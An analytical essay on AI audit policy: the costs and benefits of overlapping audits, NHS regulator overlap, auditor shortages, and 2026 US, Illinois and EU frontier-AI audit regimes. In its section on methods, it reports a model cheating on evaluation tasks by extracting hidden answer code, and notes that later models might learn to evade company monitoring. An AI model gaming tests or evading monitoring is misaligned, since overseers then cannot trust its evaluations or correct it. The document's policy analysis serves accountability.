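In *Does Public Accountability Work?* (2008), Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart observed that people claim to see both too little accountability and too much, without a convincing standard for judging either. For audits, a good basis for judging this would be a log of every serious fault, including those that caused no accident. It would record who caught each fault first, who else found it, who examined the same part but missed it, and whether any auditor had left that part to another.

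Suppose such a log covers 100 serious faults at companies that each have two auditors, A and B.

| What happened | Faults |
|---|---|
| Both auditors found it | 30 |
| Only auditor A found it | 50 |
| Only auditor B found it | 15 |
| Both examined the relevant part and missed it | 3 |
| Each left the relevant part to the other | 2 |

An accident inquiry would see only the last five faults, two of which would be clear cases of diluted responsibility. But the full log also includes 15 faults that only auditor B found. Dismissing B would mean missing those 15 and, at best, catching the other two. The critics would be right if B alone had found only two faults and each auditor had left 15 to the other.

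The log would not show whether Auditor A worked less hard because B was there. If A did, A would have found some of the 15 faults credited to B when working alone. To measure this effect, a regulator would need to compare the log with one from similar companies that have a single auditor. The log also omits faults that nobody has found yet, so its keeper should add old faults when they are discovered and check which auditors missed them.

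Auditors would have to submit their findings separately, or the first to report would get the credit for everything. They would also need to list at the start what they were leaving to others. Few people will admit after an accident that they assumed somebody else would check, but writing a one-page list of exclusions beforehand takes almost no effort. A regulator that compared the two lists could find a task nobody had been assigned before leaving it undone caused any damage.

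None of the audited bodies should keep the log, since each would be tempted to improve its own record. The log could follow the model of American aviation, where pilots and controllers report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, instead of to the FAA, which does. The log would also need protection from confidentiality rules. Germany's overseer of audit firms, for instance, could not tell BaFin or FREP when it concluded that a company's auditor had broken the rules, so neither could treat that company's accounts as riskier.

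## What each further audit costs

In the invented log of 100 faults, auditor B found 15 that no other auditor found. Whether hiring B was worthwhile also depends on what its experts could have found elsewhere, which the log doesn't record. If they would have found 30 equally serious faults at a company nobody was auditing, using them as a second check left more faults undiscovered overall.

Besides its fee, each further audit takes up the time of experts and of the company's own staff. It also gives more people access to secrets, may delay a release, and can shift attention from problems to paperwork.

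### Preparation, questions and waiting

Auditors have to do a good deal of work to protect confidential information before they can look for faults. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and the people evaluating that model work on a secret copy of METR's analysis code. New staff practise dodging awkward questions in mock interviews. Any other organisation that handles unreleased models needs similar precautions, and has to repeat some of them for every audit.

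These precautions limit a risk that grows with each firm given access. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, but its description of the log gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how large the risk is. Auditors have secrets to protect too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. For example, a developer could keep a copy of an auditor's private test questions.

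The company's staff also lose time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, is quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* He thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". A company can send the same documents to four auditors with almost no extra work, but an engineer has to sit through four interviews. Often the engineer who can explain a safeguard would otherwise be repairing it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information during a one-month assessment. METR thanks their staff for "substantial effort" but does not say how many hours it took.

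If auditors stayed inside one company for a long time, their preparation would serve many audits. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). But Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko also interviewed, calls embedding auditors a recipe for "cultural capture", and Chiodo expects auditors who go to staff drinks to find criticism harder. Bringing in a new team every year would avoid this, but each team would have to repeat the preparation.

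Delay depends on how a company schedules its audits. If each audit took four weeks, two in a row would take up about half of the 110 days between major releases. Running them at the same time would avoid the extra delay, but staff would have to answer both sets of questions at once. Some delay is useful because a company needs time to fix what the auditors find.

### More than 126 bodies in the English health service

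Overseers can accumulate without anybody planning it, as they have in the English National Health Service (NHS). In *Patient safety regulation in the NHS*, Oikonomou, Carthey and colleagues (2019) tried to list every body that regulates or formally influences patient safety there. They started with lists of inspections from five trusts, the public organisations that run hospitals and other services, and then searched the websites of regulators and their partners.

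One study found more than 126 organisations overseeing hospital trusts, in addition to 211 local groups that commissioned care. Only 18 were statutory regulators. Another 104 were bodies such as royal colleges and professional associations, most of which did not see themselves as regulators. One accreditation body could visit the same hospital separately for its tissue laboratory and its blood laboratory. Most of the overseers investigated serious incidents or supervised others' investigations, but only five could impose sanctions on a trust. The trusts were not sure how many agencies visited them or asked them for information.

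Oikonomou and colleagues conclude that the system places a "massive burden" on trusts and may distract them from their own safety projects. This is plausible, but they counted organisations, not visits, staff hours or money. Their total also overstates the number any one trust deals with, since many of the bodies would never contact it. In earlier interviews with 47 NHS organisations, which they cite, interviewees worried about the time needed to assemble evidence. Neither study measured whether the overlap made patients safer or less safe. Oikonomou and colleagues say nobody has properly assessed the costs and benefits, and call for a full costing of the time trusts spend on regulators' requests.

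Having so many overseers did not prevent gaps. Patients are at greater risk of harm when they leave hospital, but *Leaving Hospital* argues that regulators paid this risk limited attention. It attributes this to several regulators each separately focusing on the largest risks. A danger that arises between two services may look small to the regulator of either one. *Untangling the complex web of NHS patient safety bodies* reports that in 2024 the health secretary, Wes Streeting, called the system "overly complex" and ordered two reviews of it.

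The NHS evidence therefore supports the critics on how far overlap can spread, but a list of agencies can't show how much harm the overlap does. A trust might spend thousands of hours answering 30 agencies and still benefit overall if one of them found a lethal fault.

### How many people can audit frontier AI

Frontier AI has far fewer auditors than the NHS has overseers. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 only "a select few" outside evaluators had early or privileged access. By October 2026 Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and in talks with several others. The number of organisations that have examined a frontier developer in depth is probably closer to ten than to a hundred.

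Audit teams are also small. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that the METR team at Anthropic has six people and that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding audit regime. She quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of those skills: "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, calls continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that California, which passed a frontier AI law in 2025, will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

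A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months, or about four jobs per company per year. If it covered six companies and each job took six people two months, the 24 jobs would keep 24 people busy all year. A second auditor for each job would double this to 48. An established profession could easily find another 24 people, but in this field they might have to come from the teams that do the existing audits.

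The number of auditors also doesn't show which skills are in short supply. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. If only a few people outside the companies understand how a developer secures its computing hardware, two half-sized teams may both lack such an expert.

Part of the shortage may be of access rather than people. An evaluator who can use only the public version of a model may be capable of deeper work but not permitted to do it. A developer that gave such an evaluator more access would gain a second check without weakening the first. How much a duplicate audit takes away from other audits depends heavily on whether people or access is scarcer, which probably differs between specialisms.

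### Thirty expert-weeks

Suppose a regulator has 30 expert-weeks to audit one company, and each audit uses 6 of them for preparation. After t weeks of actual work, an audit misses a share e^(−t/10) of the faults, so it finds just under a tenth of the remaining faults each week.

If the regulator divides the weeks equally among several auditors who use the same method and miss faults independently, the results are as follows.

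| Audits | Weeks left for actual work | Faults that all auditors miss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 24 | 9% |
| Two | 18 | 17% |
| Three | 12 | 30% |
| Four | 6 | 55% |

The product rule still holds here. If two auditors have 9 working weeks each, each one misses 41 per cent of faults, and together they miss 17 per cent. But one auditor with 18 working weeks would also miss 17 per cent, so dividing the work catches no more faults and adds 6 weeks of preparation.

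Now suppose that 20 per cent of faults are visible only to one method, such as testing the model, and another 20 per cent only to a different method, such as examining the company's internal systems. Either method can find the remaining 60 per cent. A single audit misses all of the 20 per cent it can't see and 9.1 per cent of the rest:

20% + (80% × 9.1%) = 27%.

With two audits that use different methods, both look for 60 per cent of the faults and only one looks for each of the others:

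(60% × 16.5%) + (40% × 40.7%) = 26%.

Splitting the budget between two methods now does slightly better than one long audit, but only because the second method can find so many faults that the first can't. If the share of faults that only one method can find were below about 17.5 per cent for each method, one long audit would do better. Two audits with the same method would miss 33 per cent of the faults, the worst result.

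Preparation time matters just as much. If each audit needed only 3 weeks of preparation instead of 6, splitting would be worthwhile once each method's unique finds made up about 5 per cent of all faults. A developer could therefore make a second audit much easier to justify by keeping its records in order and a secure workspace ready for visiting auditors.

The regulator might do better still by hiring one team that knows both methods. If the team had to prepare only once, it could spend 12 weeks on each method and miss about 17 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia where one organisation lacks all the necessary skills. But a single team would offer less protection against capture than separate firms, and the two methods may need such different access that preparing once isn't enough.

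These results all assume a fixed budget. If the second audit brought its own 30 expert-weeks, the two would miss only about 4 per cent. Advocates of several auditors often assume this extra budget, while critics assume a fixed one, so both can be right about the effect of a second audit. The example also leaves out any drop in effort when auditors know about each other, which would count against splitting the budget.

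Real methods differ in what they can detect. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long a human professional would need. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust. A second team running the same tasks would have had the same difficulty.

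METR added that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot establish whether later models are merely learning to evade the company's monitoring. That would require deep access to internal systems. Even a short audit of those systems could therefore be worth more than extra weeks of the same testing, which would not reveal the problem.

### Does demand create auditors?

Defenders of early duplication can reply that the supply of experts isn't fixed. Auditors learn from carrying out an audit even when they find nothing new, and steady demand gives firms a reason to hire and train. On this view, some overlap now helps ensure that there are enough auditors later.

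Several proposals are meant to increase the supply of independent auditors. Irwin reports that two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until enough independent auditors exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Developers that opted in would pay fees to help support new audit firms.

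In the fixed-budget example, two audits with the same method would need 36 expert-weeks to match one audit with 30. If a year of duplication trained enough people to add 6 expert-weeks a year, which isn't a demanding target, that would make up for the second preparation from then on. But trainees could also learn by joining the first team, which would avoid the second preparation but wouldn't produce a rival firm. And a new auditor that hires its staff from a developer's safety team moves expertise without adding any.

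Accenture's work for Anthropic shows that large firms are entering the field, but not that duplication attracted them or that they are good at finding faults. The American grant audits had enough auditors, and about a third were still unacceptable.

### Hours and findings

Judging whether further audits are worth their cost would require auditors to publish the hours and findings of each one. They could add these to the log of who caught what, separating hours spent preparing from hours spent auditing and recording when they found each fault. The company would add its own staff's hours and the length of any delay the audit caused to the release.

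Records of when real audits found each fault would be especially useful, because a regulator could use them to judge whether to extend the first audit or pay for a second. In the example with two methods, the last week of a single long audit finds fewer than 1 per cent of all the faults. A week of work with the other method at that point would find more than 2 per cent, once its 6 weeks of preparation were over.

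Current reports don't allow this. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the access OpenAI gave and explains that the company reviewed the text, but it does not say how long the work took. Companies may also withhold findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Anyone checking METR's reasoning would need their own access and would have to pay for the preparation again. Companies would have less reason to redact hours and counts of faults, which would reveal much less to a competitor.

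Counting faults could tempt auditors to report many trivial ones. Each fault in the log would therefore need a grade for seriousness, assigned by someone other than the auditor.

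## Audit regimes for frontier AI in 2026: where they overlap and where they leave gaps

By early December 2026, no law in the United States had yet required a frontier AI developer to undergo an outside safety audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one, starting in 2028. Until then, companies hire outside auditors mainly because they have committed to it, either in promises to the White House or under the European Union's code of practice. Bills in Congress would add federal audits, and legislators have argued about whether state audits should remain alongside them.

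### Laws, pledges and bills

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they can comply by saying that none did. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues) explains that the law relies on companies to choose their own safety practices and publish the evidence, then gives government bodies power to check the claims. The law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy.

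Other state measures concern the auditors themselves. In California, SB 813 deals with standards for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with a registry of AI auditors. Virginia's HB 797 also deals with private verifiers. Such measures could keep out unqualified firms, but a registry does not require developers to hire the firms on it.

Illinois went further with SB 315. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The yearly audit examines whether the developer has met its duties under the act, including following its own framework, and whether its internal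 controls work.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill with four colleagues on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require two kinds of audit. The first is a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The second applies only to companies that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A federally licensed verifier would have to judge whether their safeguards are good enough and report at least every six months.

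H.R. 9925 is not close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had cleared over the summer had reached the floor. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is not formally on the new version, although he and Trahan are still talking. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January must be reintroduced.

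The White House accord of September 2026, signed by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, is already in effect but is not binding. Stan lists the deadlines the companies agreed on in December with the administration's AI task force. The internal team and external auditor are due by the end of that month, when each company should also announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

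The European Union's code of practice is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. A signatory must have both its own staff and qualified outsiders evaluate any model that poses systemic risks. It may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

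| Regime | Who audits | What they examine | Access | Who sees the result | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Nobody has to | No compulsory audit; the company publishes its own assessments | No right of access for outsiders | The public sees the company's summaries | The state attorney general may seek penalties for violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | A third party the developer hires, yearly | Compliance with the act and the company's framework; internal controls | All necessary materials | Two state offices and the public, with redactions | The state attorney general may seek up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
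| H.R. 9925, compliance audit (bill) | A third party the developer hires, yearly | Compliance with the company's framework; internal controls | Records, staff and systems | The Commerce Department in full; the public and attorneys general with redactions | Federal or state attorneys general may seek up to $1 million per violation per day |
| H.R. 9925, verification (bill) | A licensed verifier the developer hires, at least every six months | Whether safeguards are adequate | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The Commerce Department and the developer at the same time; the public with redactions | The developer must respond; the verifier must refer imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary |
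| White House accord (voluntary) | An auditor the developer hires | Whether internal controls work | No published minimum | A committee of the company's board | The internal team addresses the risk and the committee oversees it |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | The model's systemic risks | Enough access, information and time to test the model | The EU's AI Office | The company reconsiders whether the risk is acceptable; the European Commission may intervene under the AI Act |

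The companies also face government reviews outside these regimes. In June, Roll Call (2026) reported on an executive order that sets up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Hashim and colleagues say that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

### Several audits of the same promises

The most common question in the table is whether a company follows its own framework. If H.R. 9925 became law alongside the Illinois statute, the largest developers would have to answer it three times, once to the Illinois auditor and twice under the federal bill, to the compliance auditor and the licensed verifier. The verifier's main job is to judge whether the framework is any good, but H.R. 9925 also requires the developer to report the verifier's view of the developer's "conformance" with it.

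This overlap need not produce three separate checks. The two compliance audits are so similar that one firm could probably do both with a single set of interviews. Both cover whether the developer has "substantially complied" and how well its internal controls work, and both lead to a redacted report within 30 days. A company would have a strong incentive to hire only one firm, since a second would cost more and could only add adverse findings. The two laws would then overlap without a second firm looking for faults the first had missed.

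Even separate audit firms would miss the same problems, because each would check the company against commitments the company wrote itself. Suppose a framework commits a developer to test whether its model helps people make weapons, but only in English. An auditor who finds that the developer ran every English test properly must report compliance, even if the model freely answers the same questions in Korean.

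Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's safety programme has 100 weaknesses, of which 60 breach its framework and 40 are permitted by it. A compliance auditor misses 20 per cent of the breaches and all 40 permitted weaknesses, because it checks only for breaches, so 52 remain. A second, fully independent compliance auditor reduces this to about 42, and adding more could never bring it below 40. If the second auditor is instead a verifier who judges whether the safeguards are adequate and misses 40 per cent of all weaknesses, only about 21 remain, even though the verifier misses twice as large a share of the breaches as a compliance auditor does.

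Compliance audits can also give companies a reason to promise less. The Illinois act penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, as H.R. 9925 would, so a vague framework is legally safer than a demanding one. To discourage companies from quietly weakening their frameworks, Illinois requires them to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. H.R. 9925 would do the same and would also have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for every framework. The quality of those requirements would matter a great deal, because if they omitted a danger, every compliance auditor in the country could miss it.

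### Where a second regime would find something new

The European evaluators and the Illinois auditors could back each other up well. Suppose a developer's testing software breaks and records refusals that the model never gave. An auditor who compares the records with the framework may see nothing wrong, but an evaluator who asks the model the same questions again will get different answers. Conversely, an evaluator who receives a safer version of the model than the one customers use can't tell this from its answers, but an auditor with access to the release records might notice.

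This works only if somebody compares the two results. The AI Office in Europe receives the evaluator's report, while the offices in Illinois receive a redacted audit, so no public body would have both in full. It also depends on outsiders carrying out the European evaluation, so both exceptions to outside evaluation can weaken it. If evaluators are scarce, a company can truthfully report that it found none. If an earlier evaluation missed a danger, a later model can be exempted from outside testing because it resembles the one that wrongly passed.

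The federal verifier would address a different question from the other auditors, and the example shows that this can matter more than having a better auditor. But that question is hard to answer consistently. H.R. 9925 treats safeguards as acceptable if they are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about the benefits of a better coding assistant or the chance of an engineered epidemic. The medical device regulators had similar trouble when they applied different criteria to the same reports.

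Several provisions of H.R. 9925 would make a verifier's work more reliable. The verifier sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it from the department. A verifier may subcontract specialised work but stays fully responsible for it. The department can order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, which is a form of backcheck, but the bill does not require any such checks, random or otherwise.

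The department must also revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Each verifier would therefore answer for its own misses, and Cheng's model predicts that a checker will keep working hard under that condition. The rule might also encourage verifiers to recommend every remedy they can think of, since a long list protects them and takes little effort to write. Victims of a disaster could rarely sue a verifier, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic losses unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

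Developers pay every auditor in the table that they must hire. H.R. 9925 bars a developer from tying a compliance auditor's fee to the result, and bars either party from holding a financial interest in the other. Those rules remove the crudest incentives to favor the developer, but the developer still chooses which auditor to hire next year, as the Gujarat factories did under the old system.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three frontier AI bills now before Congress, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months, which they call "a very, very long wait". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model but, like the FRONTIER Act, would leave testing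 to private verifiers. Government evaluators and a private auditor would use different methods and be paid by different parties.

### What no audit reaches

The most obvious gap is the year between the accord's deadline and the first Illinois audits. The accord's companies should have auditors by 31 December 2026, and the Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028. Developers release a major model about every 110 days, so each could release three in that time. During that year the accord will be the only American commitment to an outside audit, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December 2026, publish nothing in 2027 and still have kept its promise on auditors.

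The accord's dates are also in an awkward order. An audit needs stated criteria, but the companies do not have to have minimum standards for their controls until a month after they hire an auditor to check them. The board committees may meet by the end of January, when most auditors will have barely started. A first meeting can still be useful for settling what the auditor will examine, if the committee does not treat an absence of findings as good news.

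The missing criteria may come from the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Shared standards would let outsiders compare one company's audit with another's. But the companies would be writing the standards their own auditors apply, and if they left out a danger that was inconvenient for all of them, every audit could miss it.

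Another gap arises from how the laws define a large developer. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on training over three years but earned only $20 million, because it had barely begun to sell anything, would fall below the revenue thresholds of $500 million in Illinois and $50 million in H.R. 9925. Neither would require an audit, however dangerous the laboratory's model. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford an auditor, but a company that can spend $3 billion can afford one too. A threshold based on spending alone would close the gap.

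The laws cover some dangers that earlier audits tended to leave out. According to LegiScan's summary, the Illinois act requires frameworks to address the risks of using models inside the company, and H.R. 9925 also applies its verification to internal use. An audit would therefore cover staff misuse of an unreleased model, which nobody checked in the imaginary assurance map, but the compliance auditor would still examine only what the company had promised to do about it.

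### Who must act on a bad finding

Suppose an auditor discovers in March that a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the company plans to release the model in April. Each regime allows someone to respond but imposes few duties to do so.

Under the accord, the auditor reports risks to the company's board committee. The committee can press managers to delay, and the internal team is supposed to address the risk, but the audit process does not require anyone to tell a public body. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord itself "nonbinding".

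In Illinois, the auditor would describe any departure from the act and recommend improvements. The developer would then have 30 days to send the state a redacted copy of the report, and the model could be on sale by then. If the developer's framework had permitted the release, there might be no departure to report. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and may seek a penalty, but the audit mainly helps punish broken promises and is poorly suited to stopping a launch.

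H.R. 9925 comes closest to naming who must act. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and violating the order could cost $10 million a day. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Because the bill allows the Secretary to act but doesn't require it, a Secretary who read the referral and did nothing would not obviously have broken the law.

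The same bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make clear who is responsible, which Nimrod and Wirecard show is valuable. But it would also leave no federal backup if the Secretary is slow, mistaken or too friendly with the industry. During the 737 MAX crisis, other countries' regulators could ground the aircraft while the American one hesitated.

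Findings that are serious but not imminent get weaker treatment. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. If it isn't, the department learns of it within 30 days of the original report. What happens next is unclear because the department must still write the rules on when a developer must correct a fault.

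In Europe, the signatory itself first decides whether the risk remains acceptable. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand changes to a model, restrict it, or fine its provider, but it too has no automatic duty to act.

Some discretion is sensible, because an auditor may be wrong and a compulsory halt after every alarm would stop many safe models. Legislators could keep that discretion but require the Secretary to answer each referral within a few days, in a signed statement giving reasons for issuing an order or leaving the model alone. This would make it clear that the Secretary was responsible for the decision.

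### State audits and a national standard

H.R. 9925 would have removed much of the overlap between federal and state audits by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would have left states free to regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. It is unclear whether existing obligations count as "new", but the sponsors say in their summary that the clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

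The sponsors argue that companies and the public need one set of rules. According to the press release on Capitol Releases, the bill creates "a uniform national standard" for transparency, auditing and reporting, to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Trahan said in the release that Americans deserve confidence that companies are developing the most powerful models responsibly. On this view, a strong federal audit protects people in all fifty states, including those whose legislatures would never require one.

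An earlier and broader version, the discussion draft of June 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it "a disastrous proposal", objecting that it would stop states from acting and leave oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reported opposition from industry and labour groups.

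The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the text and narrowed the override, according to a later release on Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Public Knowledge supported the new bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, who had criticised the June draft, said in a statement on the same site that the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence".

The patchwork of state laws was still small in 2026. Levi and colleagues say that the Illinois act generally tracks the laws in California and New York. The three differ on details, such as whether companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours or 15 days, and whether the threshold for a catastrophe is harm to more than 50 people or to 100. A company could satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. The Illinois act also has provisions for fitting in with certain other regimes. The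 sponsors' case is therefore stronger as a warning about laws that many more states might pass than as a description of the existing three.

Critics have a strong case about timing, because the override in H.R. 9925 takes effect immediately, whereas most federal duties begin later. If Congress had passed the bill on 1 July 2027, states would have immediately lost their power to require incident reports, but the federal reporting system might not have opened until late December. The first Illinois audits would not have begun in January 2028 as planned, and developers would have had until July 2028 to hire a federal compliance auditor. The stronger federal check, by licensed verifiers, could have started even later, because its deadline would have been a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client.

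The delay should be weighed against the gaps in the states' rules. No state law described here requires anyone to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and none gives an official a specific power to halt a model, as H.R. 9925 does for the Commerce Secretary. If the federal system worked, a six-month wait for it could be worthwhile. But if the department missed its deadlines or licensed nobody, the country would lose a modest audit and have no other in its place.

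Losing the Illinois audit would do little harm to fault-finding once the federal one was running, because the two are nearly identical. The larger loss would be a second government with its own authority to demand an audit. H.R. 9925 would preserve part of this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and sue developers over violations. If the federal Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, but it could resume if the federal case ended without a ruling on the merits. This would avoid punishing a company twice while keeping the state available as a second enforcer. But the states would be enforcing federal standards, and could do nothing if a federal official set them too low.

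By December the debate had moved towards the critics' position. Trahan's revised bill, the SAFE AI bill and the MONITOR bill do not override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". A company could then have to pay for nearly identical state and federal audits indefinitely. Congress could prevent both a gap in auditing and lasting duplication by ending each developer's state audit only when the federal government had received that developer's first completed federal audit.

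### Machinery in Europe

The European Union made a similar choice about factory machines and robots. Its AI Act sets directly applicable rules for high-risk AI, including AI that controls the safety of certain products. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, removed machinery from those rules. Its supporters wanted to end double regulation, since companies that build AI-guided robots must already meet the safety requirements of the Union's machinery law.

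Trade unionists object that the change will leave people who work beside these machines without the specific safeguards the AI Act would have given them until new rules for AI come in under the machinery law. Even someone who prefers one law to two could make this objection if they doubted that the new rules would arrive soon or be as strong.

Both sides describe the change slightly inaccurately. The AI Act already obliged manufacturers to have its requirements checked as part of the assessment under the product law, so "double regulation" did not mean two separate audits. The change therefore spares manufacturers the work of reconciling two sets of requirements more than it spares them a second audit. The protections had not yet begun to apply to machinery, so workers lose safeguards that were due to take effect, though the ordinary machinery rules still apply. The harm depends on how long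 the replacement takes and what it contains.

The EU could have kept machinery under the AI Act until the new rules were ready. Manufacturers would then have had to prepare for one set of requirements and later adapt to another, which is expensive for a company that designs a machine years before selling it. A legislator who removes an overlap has to decide whether manufacturers should bear that expense or workers the risk of a gap.

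## How to choose the smallest sufficient set of audits

A regulator, legislature or company board that wants to drop an overlapping audit needs to know whether the remaining audits would still catch enough. It can look for a minimal sufficient set, which is a set of audits that meets every detection target and would fail at least one of them if it lost any audit. The search takes eight steps:

1. List the ways in which the company could fail.
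2. Set a tolerable miss rate for each, lower for worse failures.
3. List the candidate audits, with what each costs and what it can detect.
4. Group the audits that share a method, evidence or a paymaster.
5. Find the cheapest set that meets every target.
6. Remove each audit in turn to confirm that the set needs it.
7. Name one body that must act on each kind of finding.
8. Test the set with planted faults and revise it.

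The company has to supply much of the information, but it should not run the procedure, because it would benefit from a short list of failures and lenient targets.

### Failures and targets

Brundage and colleagues offer a starting list of four categories: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by an AI system, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared these with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every incident that involved a frontier system and did very significant harm.

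Past incidents can't show that the categories will cover future ones, and the categories are too broad for choosing audits. "Information security" includes both the theft of a model and the sabotage of its training data, which need different checks. A useful entry is specific enough that somebody could plant an example of it.

The list also has to cover more than the company's best-known product. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit can be accurate about what it examined but still give a wrong picture of the company. The auditor may test the public model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and the company may protect its public service well but its training computers poorly. The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that a badly designed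 assessment system could miss the most consequential sources of risk.

The tolerable miss rate depends on how often a fault arises and how much harm it does. Suppose one new model in five has a dangerous capability that its developer hasn't noticed. If the audits miss 5 per cent of these, about one model in 100 will go on sale with an undetected danger. A government that would accept only one in 1,000 needs a miss rate of 0.5 per cent, which would take far more auditing. Experts can estimate how often the fault arises, but how many dangerous releases to tolerate is a political choice, so a public body should make it and publish its reasons.

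A target can be looser if someone can still repair the damage from a miss. For example, a company that has broken its own record-keeping rule can start keeping records, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Candidate audits and their depth

For each candidate audit, the regulator needs the full cost, including preparation and company staff time, and a miss rate for every failure on the list. Many of these rates will be close to 100 per cent. Hackers hired to steal a model, for example, will learn little about whether it can help design a virus.

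Both numbers depend on how deep the audit goes. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe what an auditor can and can't conclude from a given amount of time and access. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
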